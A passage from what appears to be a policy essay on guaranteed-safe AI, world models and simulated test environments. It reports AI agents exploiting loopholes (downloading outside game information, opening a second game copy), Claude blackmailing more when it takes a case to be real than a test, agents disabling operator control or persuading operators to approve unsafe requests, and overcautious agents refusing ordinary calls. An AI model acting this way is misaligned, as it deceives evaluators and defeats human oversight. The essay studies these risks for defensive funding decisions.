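A better reply is to limit the guarantees to engineered systems and describe everything else cautiously. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining a strong model of a machine with a weaker model of its social surroundings. The weaker model can list everything people might do without predicting what they will do. Suppose customers in the city may use anything from 100 to 165 MW. With four lines in service, each carries at most 41.25 MW, so the operators can prove that no line exceeds its 50 MW limit, whatever the customers do. With three lines, each could carry up to 55 MW, so the proof fails.

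Engineers call such a description a sound over-approximation, because it includes every real possibility and perhaps some unreal ones. It works for electricity demand because the range is narrow enough to be useful. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce an over-approximation for human psychology. If the model allowed a reader to respond to a chatbot's sentence in any way, the verifier would have to block every sentence.

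Choosing the specification carefully can also avoid the hardest modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its software could compare each order with a list, which needs no model of the human body. The proof would then cover only the pathogens on the list, so it wouldn't address Dickson's case of a new virus.

Run-time monitoring deals with assumptions that may stop being true. In the framework paper's example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether conditions still match those in the world model. If they don't, or soon won't, a backup system takes over and enforces a smaller set of safety rules that depend on weaker assumptions. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* says software may be able to monitor assumptions about response times, permissions and sensor errors, but those about human motives and future institutions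 may be hard to check directly.

A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee. The tank's guarantee depends on an assumed flow rate, so a flow meter is useful, but it has to warn early enough. If it detects the excessive flow one second after the valve opens at 93 litres, the tank holds 95.5 litres and the valve can't close for another two seconds. The tank will overflow unless it also has an emergency drain. For an irreversible action, the monitor would have to detect the false assumption before the agent acted.

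The proponents have the better case on machines, software and well-measured networks, while the critics have the better case on biology and persuasion. ARIA's shift from physical systems towards software is consistent with this division.

### Readable models as planning tools

The auditability test assumes that making a model readable adds little to what a planner can do with it. Experiments with language models contradict this. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write models in PDDL, a standard planning language. Each entry states what must be true before an action and what will be true afterwards. For example, a robot must be holding a block before putting it down, and its hand is empty afterwards.

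GPT-4 wrote entries for 41 actions, and people corrected the mistakes after reading an English translation. A conventional planning program then used the corrected models to solve 48 difficult tasks. People could also use the same models to check a language model's plans and find which conditions the plans failed to meet. Because the planner and the gatekeeper could share one file, the corrections that readability made possible improved both. The search was given to a separate program because language models were poor planners at the time. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the best language models have since caught up with conventional planners.

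World models written as ordinary code have produced stronger results. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five matches. Gemini wrote a Python program that calculated the legal moves, their results and the final score. Automated tests compared the program with the records, and Gemini revised the program until it passed every test or the attempts ran out. A standard search algorithm then ran 1,000 simulations in the program before each move.

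The resulting player beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games when Gemini chose its moves directly. Four of the games were new, so Gemini couldn't have learned them in training. In the five games without hidden information, the player did about as well as one that searched the true game code. Hidden information, such as cards, made the task harder because the program Gemini wrote also had to infer what the player couldn't see. The table gives results on matches that Gemini had not used to write the program.

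| Game with hidden information | Next state correct | Hidden history consistent with observations | Average calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 23 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 99% | 6 |
| Hand of war (new) | 98% | 94% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% | 500 |

The method could not handle gin rummy's complicated scoring, but the player still did well because Gemini was very weak at the game. The player failed to match Gemini only at Hand of war, for which the program was 98 per cent accurate.

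*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once the program exists, a planner can search with it without further training, provided the program has the rules right. In a smaller study, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a player with a code world model beat the language model that had written the code by 29 games to 1 at Connect Four. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total in language-model fees.

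The games in these studies came with written rules. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested an agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the agent had to work out the rules. It wrote a Python model of each game, checked the model against everything it had seen so far, simplified it and used it to plan. The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4.

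Rodionov's agent also had a form of run-time monitoring. A program carried out each plan, compared every predicted screen with the real one, and stopped at the first difference so that the agent could correct its model. This check helped the agent win, although it would be a safety measure on a power network.

A readable model didn't make the agents' behaviour trustworthy either. In earlier versions of the experiment, one agent appears to have downloaded outside information about its game, and another to have opened a second copy of the game to practise moves without penalty. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the loopholes.

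### When a tested model is still wrong

Aguilar Martín also found that a readable model can pass its tests and still fail when a planner relies on it. He used a board game with a tiebreak rule that decided only 2.5 per cent of games between players who moved at random, but about half of games between competent players. A code model without this rule could pass every test on random games. It was right about more than 98 per cent of the states that the planner visited, yet a planner using it scored only 0.404 per game against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 0.495 in an even match.

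He describes the expected harm from such an omission as

danger = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the test. When r is 2.5 per cent, 20 games miss the rule about 60 per cent of the time and 100 games about 8 per cent. If a power network has a failure that only one random test in 10,000 triggers, 1,000 tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A saboteur's planner, or an agent looking for a flaw in its gatekeeper, may go straight to it.

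The language models did not add the missing tiebreak rule when given more examples of play, but they encoded rules correctly when the prompt stated them. Someone who knew about the tiebreak could also have noticed that it was missing by reading the code, which would be much harder with a neural network. So auditability helps most when auditors already know what the model should contain.

Another remedy is to test the model in the situations where a planner would use it. In a second game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty model passed 2,000 random games without an error and then lost every real match. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. A gatekeeper could similarly have a planner search for blackouts and compare the model's predictions with those of a trusted simulator, if one exists.

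### Where the test works and where it misleads

The auditability test works best when attackers already know how a system behaves, or could easily find out. The HACMS attackers had the source code, so the proofs added protection without revealing anything the attackers could use. The test also works for deliberately cautious models. Knowing that customers may use between 100 and 165 MW lets operators prove that four lines are enough. A saboteur could learn from the same range that opening one switch might overload the remaining lines, but he would need a forecast of actual demand to choose when to do it.

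The test is misleading when the readable model itself contains information that is otherwise hard to get. Suppose a project turns a utility's confidential drawings into the first exact model of its network. Engineers can inspect every equation, so the project scores very well for auditability. But a saboteur who obtained the model could use proof software to search it for counterexamples, and might find a way to cause a blackout faster than by trying sequences of actions on a neural network.

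This criterion can also undervalue work on black-box models. For example, recordings of failed attempts improved a robot simulator's estimates for bad policies, but they would count for little under this criterion because they made the simulator no easier to audit.

| Project | Verdict of the auditability test | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs for software whose code is already public | Defensive | Mostly defensive |
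| A cautious model that gives only ranges | Defensive | Mostly defensive |
| The first exact, readable model of a private network | Defensive | Depends heavily on who gets a copy |
| Better risk estimates from a neural network | Hardly defensive | Often helps checking more than planning |

A funder could correct for the third case by asking applicants what the project will let defenders prove that they can't prove now, and how much better a planner with a harmful goal would do with the new model than with the models it can already get. For the private network, the utility could let a regulator's engineers audit the model in confidence and publish only the specification and the result. Everyone else would then have to trust the regulator, because they couldn't check the proof without seeing the model.

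## Simulated test environments that also train agents

An electric utility with a good model of its network can test an AI controller on the model before connecting the controller to real switches. If the controller sometimes blacks out the simulated city, the utility can refuse to buy it. But a developer who gets the same model can use it to train a more capable controller, and a saboteur can use it to train an agent that causes blackouts.

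### How a test becomes a training environment

Simulated tests and reinforcement learning both need a starting situation, a set of permitted actions and a way to score the result. On the network, the starting situation might be one of the four lines out of service and demand about to reach 165 MW. The controller may open and close switches or start the reserve generator. It scores 1 if the city keeps its power for an hour and 0 otherwise.

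Suppose a tester runs the controller 16 times and it succeeds in 4. She reports a success rate of 25 per cent, and her work is done. A developer who wants a better controller feeds the 16 scores back into it. One method compares each score with the average of the group:

A = (R − R̄) / σ

Here R is the score of one attempt, R̄ is the average (0.25) and σ is the standard deviation (0.43). Each success has an A of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The developer adjusts the neural network to make the actions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely, then runs another 16 attempts. The simulator does not change. If the developer gives 1 point for a blackout instead, the same procedure trains the saboteur's agent.

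Unlike a planner, an agent trained this way keeps its skill after it loses access to the simulator. ARIA's offer of proof-checked tasks to AI companies relies on the same feedback.

### Genie 3 and SIMA 2

From the start, Google DeepMind proposed using its Genie 3 model to train robots and autonomous systems, and also to evaluate agents and look for their weaknesses (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). The model turns a text description into a world that a person or an agent can explore at 24 frames per second. A user can change the weather or add a character partway through, which helps testers create emergencies and trainers prepare agents for them. Genie 3 receives the agent's movements but not its goal, so testers and trainers need another way to score the agent.

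*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent based on the Gemini language model. The agent sees the screen of a virtual world and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing games, then from reinforcement learning on a set of tasks. Each task had a starting state, an instruction and a function that scored the agent by verifying success.

A Genie world has no list of objects or events that such a function could check. The researchers therefore had one Gemini model propose tasks and another watch a video of each attempt and score it from 0 to 100. They trained SIMA 2 in urban worlds, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. They then tested it in natural worlds, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

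SIMA 2 had already gained most of its ability to act from training in virtual worlds. Ordinary Gemini models, which weren't trained on game actions, succeeded at only 3.2 to 7.0 per cent of the tasks in ten games and research environments, while SIMA 2 came close to human performance in the environments where it had trained. A group that releases a good test world could therefore also be releasing something that agents need for training.

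Google DeepMind has since replaced Genie 3 with Genie 4. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the new model in October, with better physics and more natural human motion. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to Google AI Ultra subscribers in November. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, again mentions training and testing agents together, as a step towards using them in the physical world. A session lasts about a minute, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3, so a tester couldn't use it to find a plan that takes more than a minute to go wrong.

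### Environments by the thousand

Software agents need environments too, and until recently these were scarce. τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, has only three. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 1,000. The model expanded 100 popular website names into scenarios such as shopping, travel and finance. For each scenario, it wrote ten tasks, a database, software functions for the agent to call, and code to check the database before and after each attempt. A language model then scored each attempt using the result of that check and a record of the agent's actions.

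The environments cost about $57 per 100. The method excludes tasks that require clicking, so it trains agents to call software functions rather than operate a screen.

The researchers trained agents in 526 of the environments using the group-comparison method, with the agents making 16 attempts at each task. They tested the agents on three benchmarks they had not used to design the environments. An agent with 8 billion parameters improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCL v3, a test of calling software functions. Training a smaller agent in only ten environments severely reduced its performance, while 100 environments improved it and 526 improved it more. One published test environment is therefore probably much less useful for training than a large, varied collection.

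Most of the improvement was on easy tasks. The 8-billion-parameter agent gained 26.7 points on the simplest BFCL tasks and 1.1 on the hardest. Wang, Xu and colleagues infer that success on hard tasks depends on abilities the model already has.

The environments also contained many mistakes. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 and found bugs in 74 and 83 per cent of them, and judged that bugs made 14.0 and 11.5 per cent of the tasks impossible. An agent in training can still learn from thousands of other attempts, but in a test every impossible task makes the agent look worse than it is. Removing these bugs may help testers more than trainers, although trainers benefit too. When the researchers scored attempts with code alone, the 8-billion-parameter agent reached only 60.0 on BFCL v3.

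*Agent-World* (2026), a later system that also generates environments, makes testing part of the process. A language model runs diagnostic attempts and identifies how they fail. Zhu and colleagues cite another system, GenEnv, in which the simulator and the agent develop together.

Companies can now generate simulated shops for less than a dollar each, so a safety group that publishes one more adds little to their agent training. A simulator of a real power network could add much more, because a language model can't write an accurate one from the utility's name.

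### What happens to a test after agents train on it

The SIMA Team used ASKA, a Viking survival game, first to test SIMA 2 and then to train it. They kept the game out of the agent's original training to see how it coped with an unfamiliar world, and it succeeded at less than a quarter of one set of tasks. They then let it practise those tasks, with a Gemini model scoring each attempt. It eventually succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game.

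SIMA 2's score in ASKA rose after practice, but the later score measured how well the agent had learned ASKA rather than how well it handled a game it had never seen. The Gemini model that guided the practice also gave the final scores, so some of the increase could have come from learning to suit that model's scoring. In a separate run, an agent that had practised this way built a shelter within an hour while people directed it. The original SIMA 2 had not got that far, so at least part of the improvement was real.

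Developers can also imitate a test without using it directly. A project called EnvScaler generated 191 training environments from existing sets of tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared agents trained in these environments with their own. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Before training | After EnvScaler | After Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 26.4 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
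| BFCL v3 | 53.8 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

EnvScaler's source tasks may have overlapped with τ²-bench. If so, the agent's 13-point gain on that benchmark overstates how much it improved at customer service.

Another possible cause is that the training made the EnvScaler agent too reluctant to act. Its score rose from 76 to 90 on the BFCL category that tests whether an agent avoids making up function calls, but fell from about 59 to 33 on two groups of ordinary requests. The comparison comes from a rival team, so it would be worth repeating. But under either explanation, an evaluator who used only τ²-bench would have thought that the agent had become much better at using tools in general.

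### Errors that the agent and the test share

An agent can pass a test run in good faith and still be dangerous if it trained in the same simulator. In the Stanford HAI interview, Amy Zegart gives the example of a self-driving car that learns in a simulated city where wet roads are less slippery than real ones. The car learns to drive too fast in the rain but scores well because the test uses the same simulated roads.

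Some illustrative figures show how bad this could be. If the driver's reaction time is ignored, a car's stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ measures the tyres' grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the simulator sets μ at 0.7 on wet roads and the true value is 0.4. In the simulator, a car travelling at 94 km/h stops in 50 metres, so the agent learns that this speed is safe when it can see 50 metres ahead. On a real road it would need about 87 metres, and it would hit an obstacle 50 metres away at about 62 km/h.

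Suppose an independent tester has a simulator that sets μ at 0.5. That value is also wrong, but the car would need 70 metres to stop in this simulator, so it would fail the test. An imperfect second simulator can still be useful, as long as it doesn't have the same errors as the first.

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that a simulator's value as evidence depends on its independence from the system under test and on whether it covers the conditions the system will meet. They also warn that shared data can make the simulator and the system fail together. Two companies could write separate simulators and still underestimate the danger of wet roads if both used recordings made mostly in dry weather.

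Training makes shared errors worse because it rewards an agent for exploiting them. Bariach, in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, compares such agents to video-game players who hunt for glitches that let them walk through walls. He also points out that learned models tend to lose rare events first, and these events, such as a child running into traffic, often matter most for safety.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the agent outside the simulator that trained it. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in the real Minecraft, where a trick that worked only in its world model would have failed. The SIMA Team's experiment with Genie 3 lacked this protection because Genie 3 generated both the urban and the natural worlds. Fei-Fei Li told Stanford HAI that leading models now get nearly perfect scores on simulated tasks, while their reliability in the real world remains limited. She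 wants rigorous field tests to remain mandatory until the measurements improve.

### Agents that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the agent behaves differently when it recognises one, as Claude appeared to do in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Suppose an agent has Claude's rates of blackmail, 55.1 per cent in cases it takes to be real and 6.5 per cent in cases it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator would observe blackmail in about 16 per cent of them (0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1), less than a third of the rate in cases the agent takes to be real. However, the experiment doesn't prove that Claude's classification of a case as real or a test caused the difference in behaviour.

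Training agents in simulators could make it easier for them to recognise tests. In Genie 4, visual details drift as a session goes on, and signs are often illegible unless the original description included their text. In Agent World Model, every task begins after the user has logged in. An agent that trained in thousands of such worlds might learn these cues even if nobody intended it to.

Developers can remove such clues by making simulators more realistic. This makes the tests more trustworthy, but it also makes training in the simulator more useful for acting in the real world. Funding realism therefore helps both testing and training, unless the test's operator controls who can train in the simulator.

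### Accidents that happen only in simulation

Training in a simulator can also make agents safer, because their dangerous mistakes there hurt no one. Waymo (2026) reports that its driverless cars had travelled nearly 200 million miles on real roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds. One simulation begins with a recording of a real car going the wrong way, then continues with generated camera and laser-sensor images as the Waymo car avoids it. Nobody could safely practise this thousands of times on a public road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes simulation as essential for both training and testing.

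Waymo's cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes on real roads than human drivers, according to company figures reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). It is hard to know how much of this reduction to credit to simulation, because other features of the cars may also contribute. A separate system in the car checks each path that the driving model proposes, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls having several kinds of sensor indispensable.

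Real roads have also exposed problems that remained after this practice in simulation. A Chinese column, DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), describes two Waymo recalls. In May, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because some might not avoid flooded roads, and in June it recalled 3,871 because some might drive into closed construction zones at high speed. Neither situation is unusual. The column cautions against simply blaming the world model, since a car might miss the signs, or might see them but prioritize avoiding another danger. Even so, the recalls support Li's view that companies can't replace road tests with simulation.

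Video models can also help find dangerous behaviour in robots. Bariach describes a Google DeepMind study that used its Veo model to predict what robots would do. In one case, a robot would have closed a laptop on scissors lying on the keyboard. The developer can add this case to the robot's training and penalize the mistake. That makes the robot safer, but the developer then needs a new case to test whether the robot has learned to check for objects in general or only for scissors on laptops.

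### Keeping a test separate from training

The simplest way for an organization that builds tests to make its work more defensive is to keep the scenarios private. The SIMA Team's results give some evidence that this works, since SIMA 2 looked close to human in familiar games but failed most of the ASKA tasks before it practised them. Scenarios don't stay private forever, because a developer whose agent takes the test can record what the agent sees. The organization can now cheaply generate new scenarios to replace used ones, but if it uses a public generator such as Agent World Model, developers can use the same program to produce similar practice material.

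Operators can also withhold scores, because developers could use them to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that would each succeed at half of all possible tasks, and tests every version on the same 100 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best version will typically score about 59 per cent. If the developer can submit only one version, this inflation disappears.

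Detailed scores are even more useful for training. SIMA 2 at first struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, so the model that set its tasks gave it more practice until it learned to use it. A developer could do the same with a report that listed an agent's weakest skills. But withholding all results would leave dangerous faults in place. If a test reveals the problem with the scissors, the operator should tell the developer and stop using that scenario as a test.

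Independent operators have less reason than developers to pass a weak system. Stanford HAI's researchers recommend that governments require independent testing, access to the simulation environment and real-world validation whenever they buy such systems. The case for this rests mainly on reasoning from examples like the slippery road. In that example, an independent operator would not help if it used the developer's simulator. Building a separate one takes data that few firms have, so the researchers also want public simulation environments and shared robot data. These would help independent testers, but they would also help train agents unless someone restricted their use.

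A licence can allow evaluation in an environment but forbid training. Licences have some influence on large companies. For example, Google DeepMind obtained permission from game studios to train and evaluate SIMA 2. But this doesn't show that a company would obey a ban that put it at a disadvantage, and a saboteur would ignore one. The EnvScaler case also suggests that a developer could easily get around a licence by reading the published tasks and generating new environments that resemble them, without copying any of the licensed software.

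The best precaution may be to choose which skills the environment teaches. A test of harmful conduct should make the harmful action easy. For example, an agent that manages the power network could have access to a clearly labelled switch that locks out its human operators. Pressing it would help the agent finish its task. Any agent can press the switch, so training teaches almost no skill. A developer can penalize agents that press it. A saboteur can reverse the penalty, but gains only an agent willing to press a labelled switch. If the agent instead had to discover which sequence of switches causes a blackout, the environment would teach it to attack power networks.

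Some indirect evidence suggests that training can change restraint and skill separately. The EnvScaler agent became better at avoiding made-up function calls but worse at making ordinary ones. Agent World Model contains no tasks in which the agent should refuse, and its scoring penalizes refusals. The 8-billion-parameter agent trained there became more skilful, but its score for avoiding made-up calls fell from 76 to 71. A larger agent's score barely changed, so the effect may not be general.

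These results concern minor mistakes, and avoiding them is much easier than resisting a chance to disable human control. An agent could also learn to leave the labelled switch alone only in scenes that resemble its training. The operator should therefore reserve some quite different temptations for the final test.

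## Whether a narrow domain limits the danger

Whether narrow models are safe to fund depends on what "narrow" means. They can seem safe because an agent that trains in a simulator of one city's electricity network learns nothing about medicine or war. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA reflected a similar judgement by keeping general machine-learning methods secret but letting teams own and sell their models of particular domains.

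### Three meanings of "narrow"

Showing that a model covers few kinds of system does not show that the model, or the method for building it, is of little use in other domains. Nor does it show that nobody could do much harm in the model's own domain, even with perfect predictions. Both are easy to assume once the model's coverage is known to be small.

| Model | Systems covered | Use in other domains | Possible harm in its own domain |
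|---|---|---|---|
| A program that plays Go | One game | Large: DeepMind later used similar methods for chess, shogi and video games | None |
| A model of one water tank | One tank | Small | Small, unless something vital depends on the tank |
| An exact model of one city's electricity network | One network | Small: its line limits are wrong for other cities | Large |
| A language model that predicts what a computer will display | Many | Large | Large |

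The Go program and the network model each cover a single system. The Go program's methods spread to many other problems without endangering anyone, but the network model is dangerous in the city it describes, even though it is useless in any other.

### Accurate weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the best example of a domain in which a model can be very accurate without giving an agent much power. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts hurricanes and typhoons. It works in steps of six hours and feeds each forecast back in to make the next, up to 15 days ahead. At each step it draws a sample from

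P(atmosphere and cyclones at step t | atmosphere at steps t − 1 and t − 2)

This formula doesn't include an action, so the model is not a full world model. A planner can't use it to find a way to steer a storm, and an agent couldn't carry out such a plan anyway.

| Measure | Earlier models | WeatherNext Cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a storm's position, 5 days ahead | 370 km (leading physics-based global system) | 230 km |
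| Average error in maximum wind speed, 3 days ahead | Specialized American regional model | 3.75 knots smaller |
| Score for predicting sudden strengthening (1 is perfect) | Just under 0.3 | 0.5 |

The physics-based system reaches an error of 230 km after about 3.75 days, so the new model gives roughly 30 hours more warning at that accuracy. Forecasters usually average several models. Adding this one to a standard American average improved position forecasts by 28 per cent, partly because its errors differ from those of the physics-based models. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall in Jamaica in 2025.

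The model is also fast enough to produce 1,000 scenarios for each storm instead of the usual 50. This matters to an official who has to decide whether to take precautions. If they cost C and would prevent a loss of L, they are worth taking when

P(damaging winds) > C / L

When C is a thousandth of L, the official needs to recognize a 0.1 per cent chance. The smallest chance above zero that 50 scenarios can show is 2 per cent, while 1,000 scenarios can show 0.1 per cent. For such decisions, Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 scenarios seven days ahead were more valuable than 50 scenarios five days ahead. The extra scenarios mainly help people preparing for rare dangers.

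A saboteur could use the forecast to choose a night when a storm will keep repair crews indoors, but public storm warnings already give him most of that information.

The method used to build a narrow model may also work in other domains. Alet and colleagues call theirs a "blueprint" for forecasting other events, such as extreme heat and rain. They trained the model on about 20 terabytes of general atmospheric data and only 10 megabytes of records of past cyclones, and each dataset improved the predictions about the other. Electricity companies also have many records of normal operation and few of disasters. If the same approach worked for blackouts, which the paper doesn't test, a harmless project would have contributed to a dangerous one.

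### Computer networks

A model of computer networks covers one kind of system, but the computers may control other things. Suppose an electric utility models its office and control-room computers, recording which accounts can log in to which machines. Although the model contains nothing about electricity, a planner could search it for a route from a receptionist's laptop to the computer that opens the power switches. A funder estimating the possible harm in a domain therefore has to include whatever the domain's systems control.

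An attacker could do a lot of harm in this domain. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a policy article by Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), describes how Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix software flaws. The organizations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, which shows that an attacker with good predictions would have many serious flaws to exploit. Mythos Preview is a language model, though, so the figure doesn't show what a narrow model of networks could find.

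### Genomes, and how long data exclusion lasts

Evo 2, a model of genomes, covers much of biology and nothing else. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that the institute and Nvidia trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. The model can predict what a change to a genome will do. In a test on BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, it was more than 90 per cent accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. If the change counts as an action and its effect as the next state, Evo 2 can serve as a world model.

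Biological models vary widely in how dangerous they are. Fattahi (2026), summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 23 per cent of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. A funder who knows only that a project is limited to biology therefore knows little about its danger, and needs to find out what the particular tool can do.

Evo 2's makers tried to reduce the danger by narrowing the model. They left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, and made sure the model would not give useful answers about them. This worked at first. Trump and colleagues report that leaving out viruses that infect humans made the model worse at predictions about them.

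Later evaluations concluded that this protection doesn't last. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) studied the same safeguard in a different family of biological models. The safeguard was moderately effective, and more so in larger models, but it wasn't durable against someone with modest resources and access to the relevant data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, which evaluated Evo 2 itself, also concluded that people might partly undo the exclusion.

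The excluded data remain public, which is the underlying policy problem. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that third parties who don't share a developer's caution can add the data themselves. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher quoted in the article, wants legitimate researchers to have access but opposes anonymous downloads. She says developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are dangerous, so some make their best guess.

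This suggests that leaving data out of a model protects against misuse only while the data are hard to get elsewhere. A utility that left its most vulnerable substation out of a published network model might get lasting protection, because the utility keeps the drawings in its own files.

Exclusion also hurts defenders. A public-health laboratory that used the filtered model to assess a new virus would get worse predictions. A gatekeeper would too, because it can't reliably warn about organisms that its world model doesn't cover.

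### Predicting human choices

A model of human choice covers one kind of system, but people take part in almost every other domain. The best-known such model is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents it as an alternative to models that each handle one problem. Prospect theory, for example, is an influential account of how people make choices, but it doesn't cover how they learn, plan or explore.

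Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts the choices that participants make in such experiments. Pirolli notes in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur outperformed every model specialized for a single task. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), it also predicted behaviour well in tasks outside its training data.

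Pirolli objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) similarly states that models of this type "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but this limitation offers little protection against misuse, because a manipulator needs to know only what people will do.

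Suppose an agent needs any one of 20 operators to approve an unsafe request. If each has a 3 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 per cent

If a model of human choice helps the agent find wording that raises each operator's chance to 10 per cent, the figure becomes 88 per cent. Choices in a psychology experiment differ greatly from a conversation in a control room, so Centaur may currently be of little use for this. But a successor trained on real conversations could be dangerous even if it contained no information about electricity.

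Defenders need such models too, because a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot has to predict how people will respond to flattery. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can model this well enough. Centaur may help, because Binz and colleagues have also used it to revise a readable model of one task until its predictions were nearly as good as Centaur's.

### What ARIA's criteria select for

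In 2024, Dalrymple listed seven criteria for choosing the areas where ARIA would first demonstrate a gatekeeper. Most concern whether a demonstration would succeed and whether anyone would want the result.

| Criterion | What it asks for | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Versions of the problem ranging from trivial to beyond today's methods | Measurable progress |
| Known in principle | Broad scientific agreement about how the system works, and adequate measurements | Feasibility |
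| Predictable in principle | Forecasts that small differences in the starting conditions don't swamp | Feasibility |
| Need for high trust | Safety-critical or mission-critical work where unreliability is holding AI back | Demand for guarantees |
| Absence of bias | Unbiased data and models, or a plan to deal with bias | Fairness |
| Large-scale relevance | Benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Economic value |
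| Existing baseline | Present-day predictors or controllers for comparison | Measurable progress |

The two feasibility criteria reduce the risk of accidents caused by a bad model. If scientists understand a system and can measure it, they are more likely to build a model accurate enough for a gatekeeper. The criteria also rule out problems for which nobody could yet give a sound guarantee, such as proving a new virus harmless.

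None of the seven criteria covers deliberate misuse of the model. Dangerous domains may even meet the criteria for trust and scale more easily, because a system whose accidental failure would do great harm is often an attractive target. Electricity networks easily meet all seven. Weather fits less clearly because the atmosphere is chaotic, although Dalrymple included it on his list of possible areas. A funder who relied on the criteria alone could therefore prefer electricity networks to weather, even though they have more potential for misuse.

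Dalrymple did address misuse elsewhere in the plan. He wanted groups of affected people to help decide whether to deploy, release or publish each result. However, his secrecy rules did not cover the domain models, which makes sense for a model of supermarket deliveries but much less sense for an exact model of a national grid.

In the 2026 thesis, Ammann drops the list and asks for large social or economic benefits and for problems that extend what formal methods can do. Ammann acknowledges that some applications may have sensitive components but gives no test for identifying them.

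ARIA could create such a test by extending the baseline criterion. Applicants already had to name an existing predictor or controller to compare with their own, and they could repeat the comparison for a planner with a harmful goal.

### When narrow models combine

Even a model that is harmless by itself may become dangerous when combined with others. ARIA's planned modelling language is meant to make combining models easy. Dalrymple wanted it to generalize many existing languages, including differential equations and several kinds of probabilistic model, so that experts in different fields could connect their work. One of his examples is a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. An epidemic model could then supply part of the input to a model of the power grid.

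Suppose a saboteur has only a model of the four-line network. At the usual demand of 120 MW, he would have to open two switches to cause a blackout. Now suppose he also has a weather model, which predicts a freezing evening, and a model of household behaviour, which predicts that heating will raise demand to 165 MW. Opening one switch that evening would be enough to overload the other three lines. He could not find this plan with any one of the models alone. The operators can combine the same models to find it, and postpone any maintenance that would take a line out of service.

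Reviewing every combination is impractical. With n models, the number of combinations of two or more is

2ⁿ − n − 1

Ten models can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, while reviewing each model separately takes 10 reviews. Most combinations would be pointless, but a reviewer may not be able to tell which ones matter by looking at each model alone.

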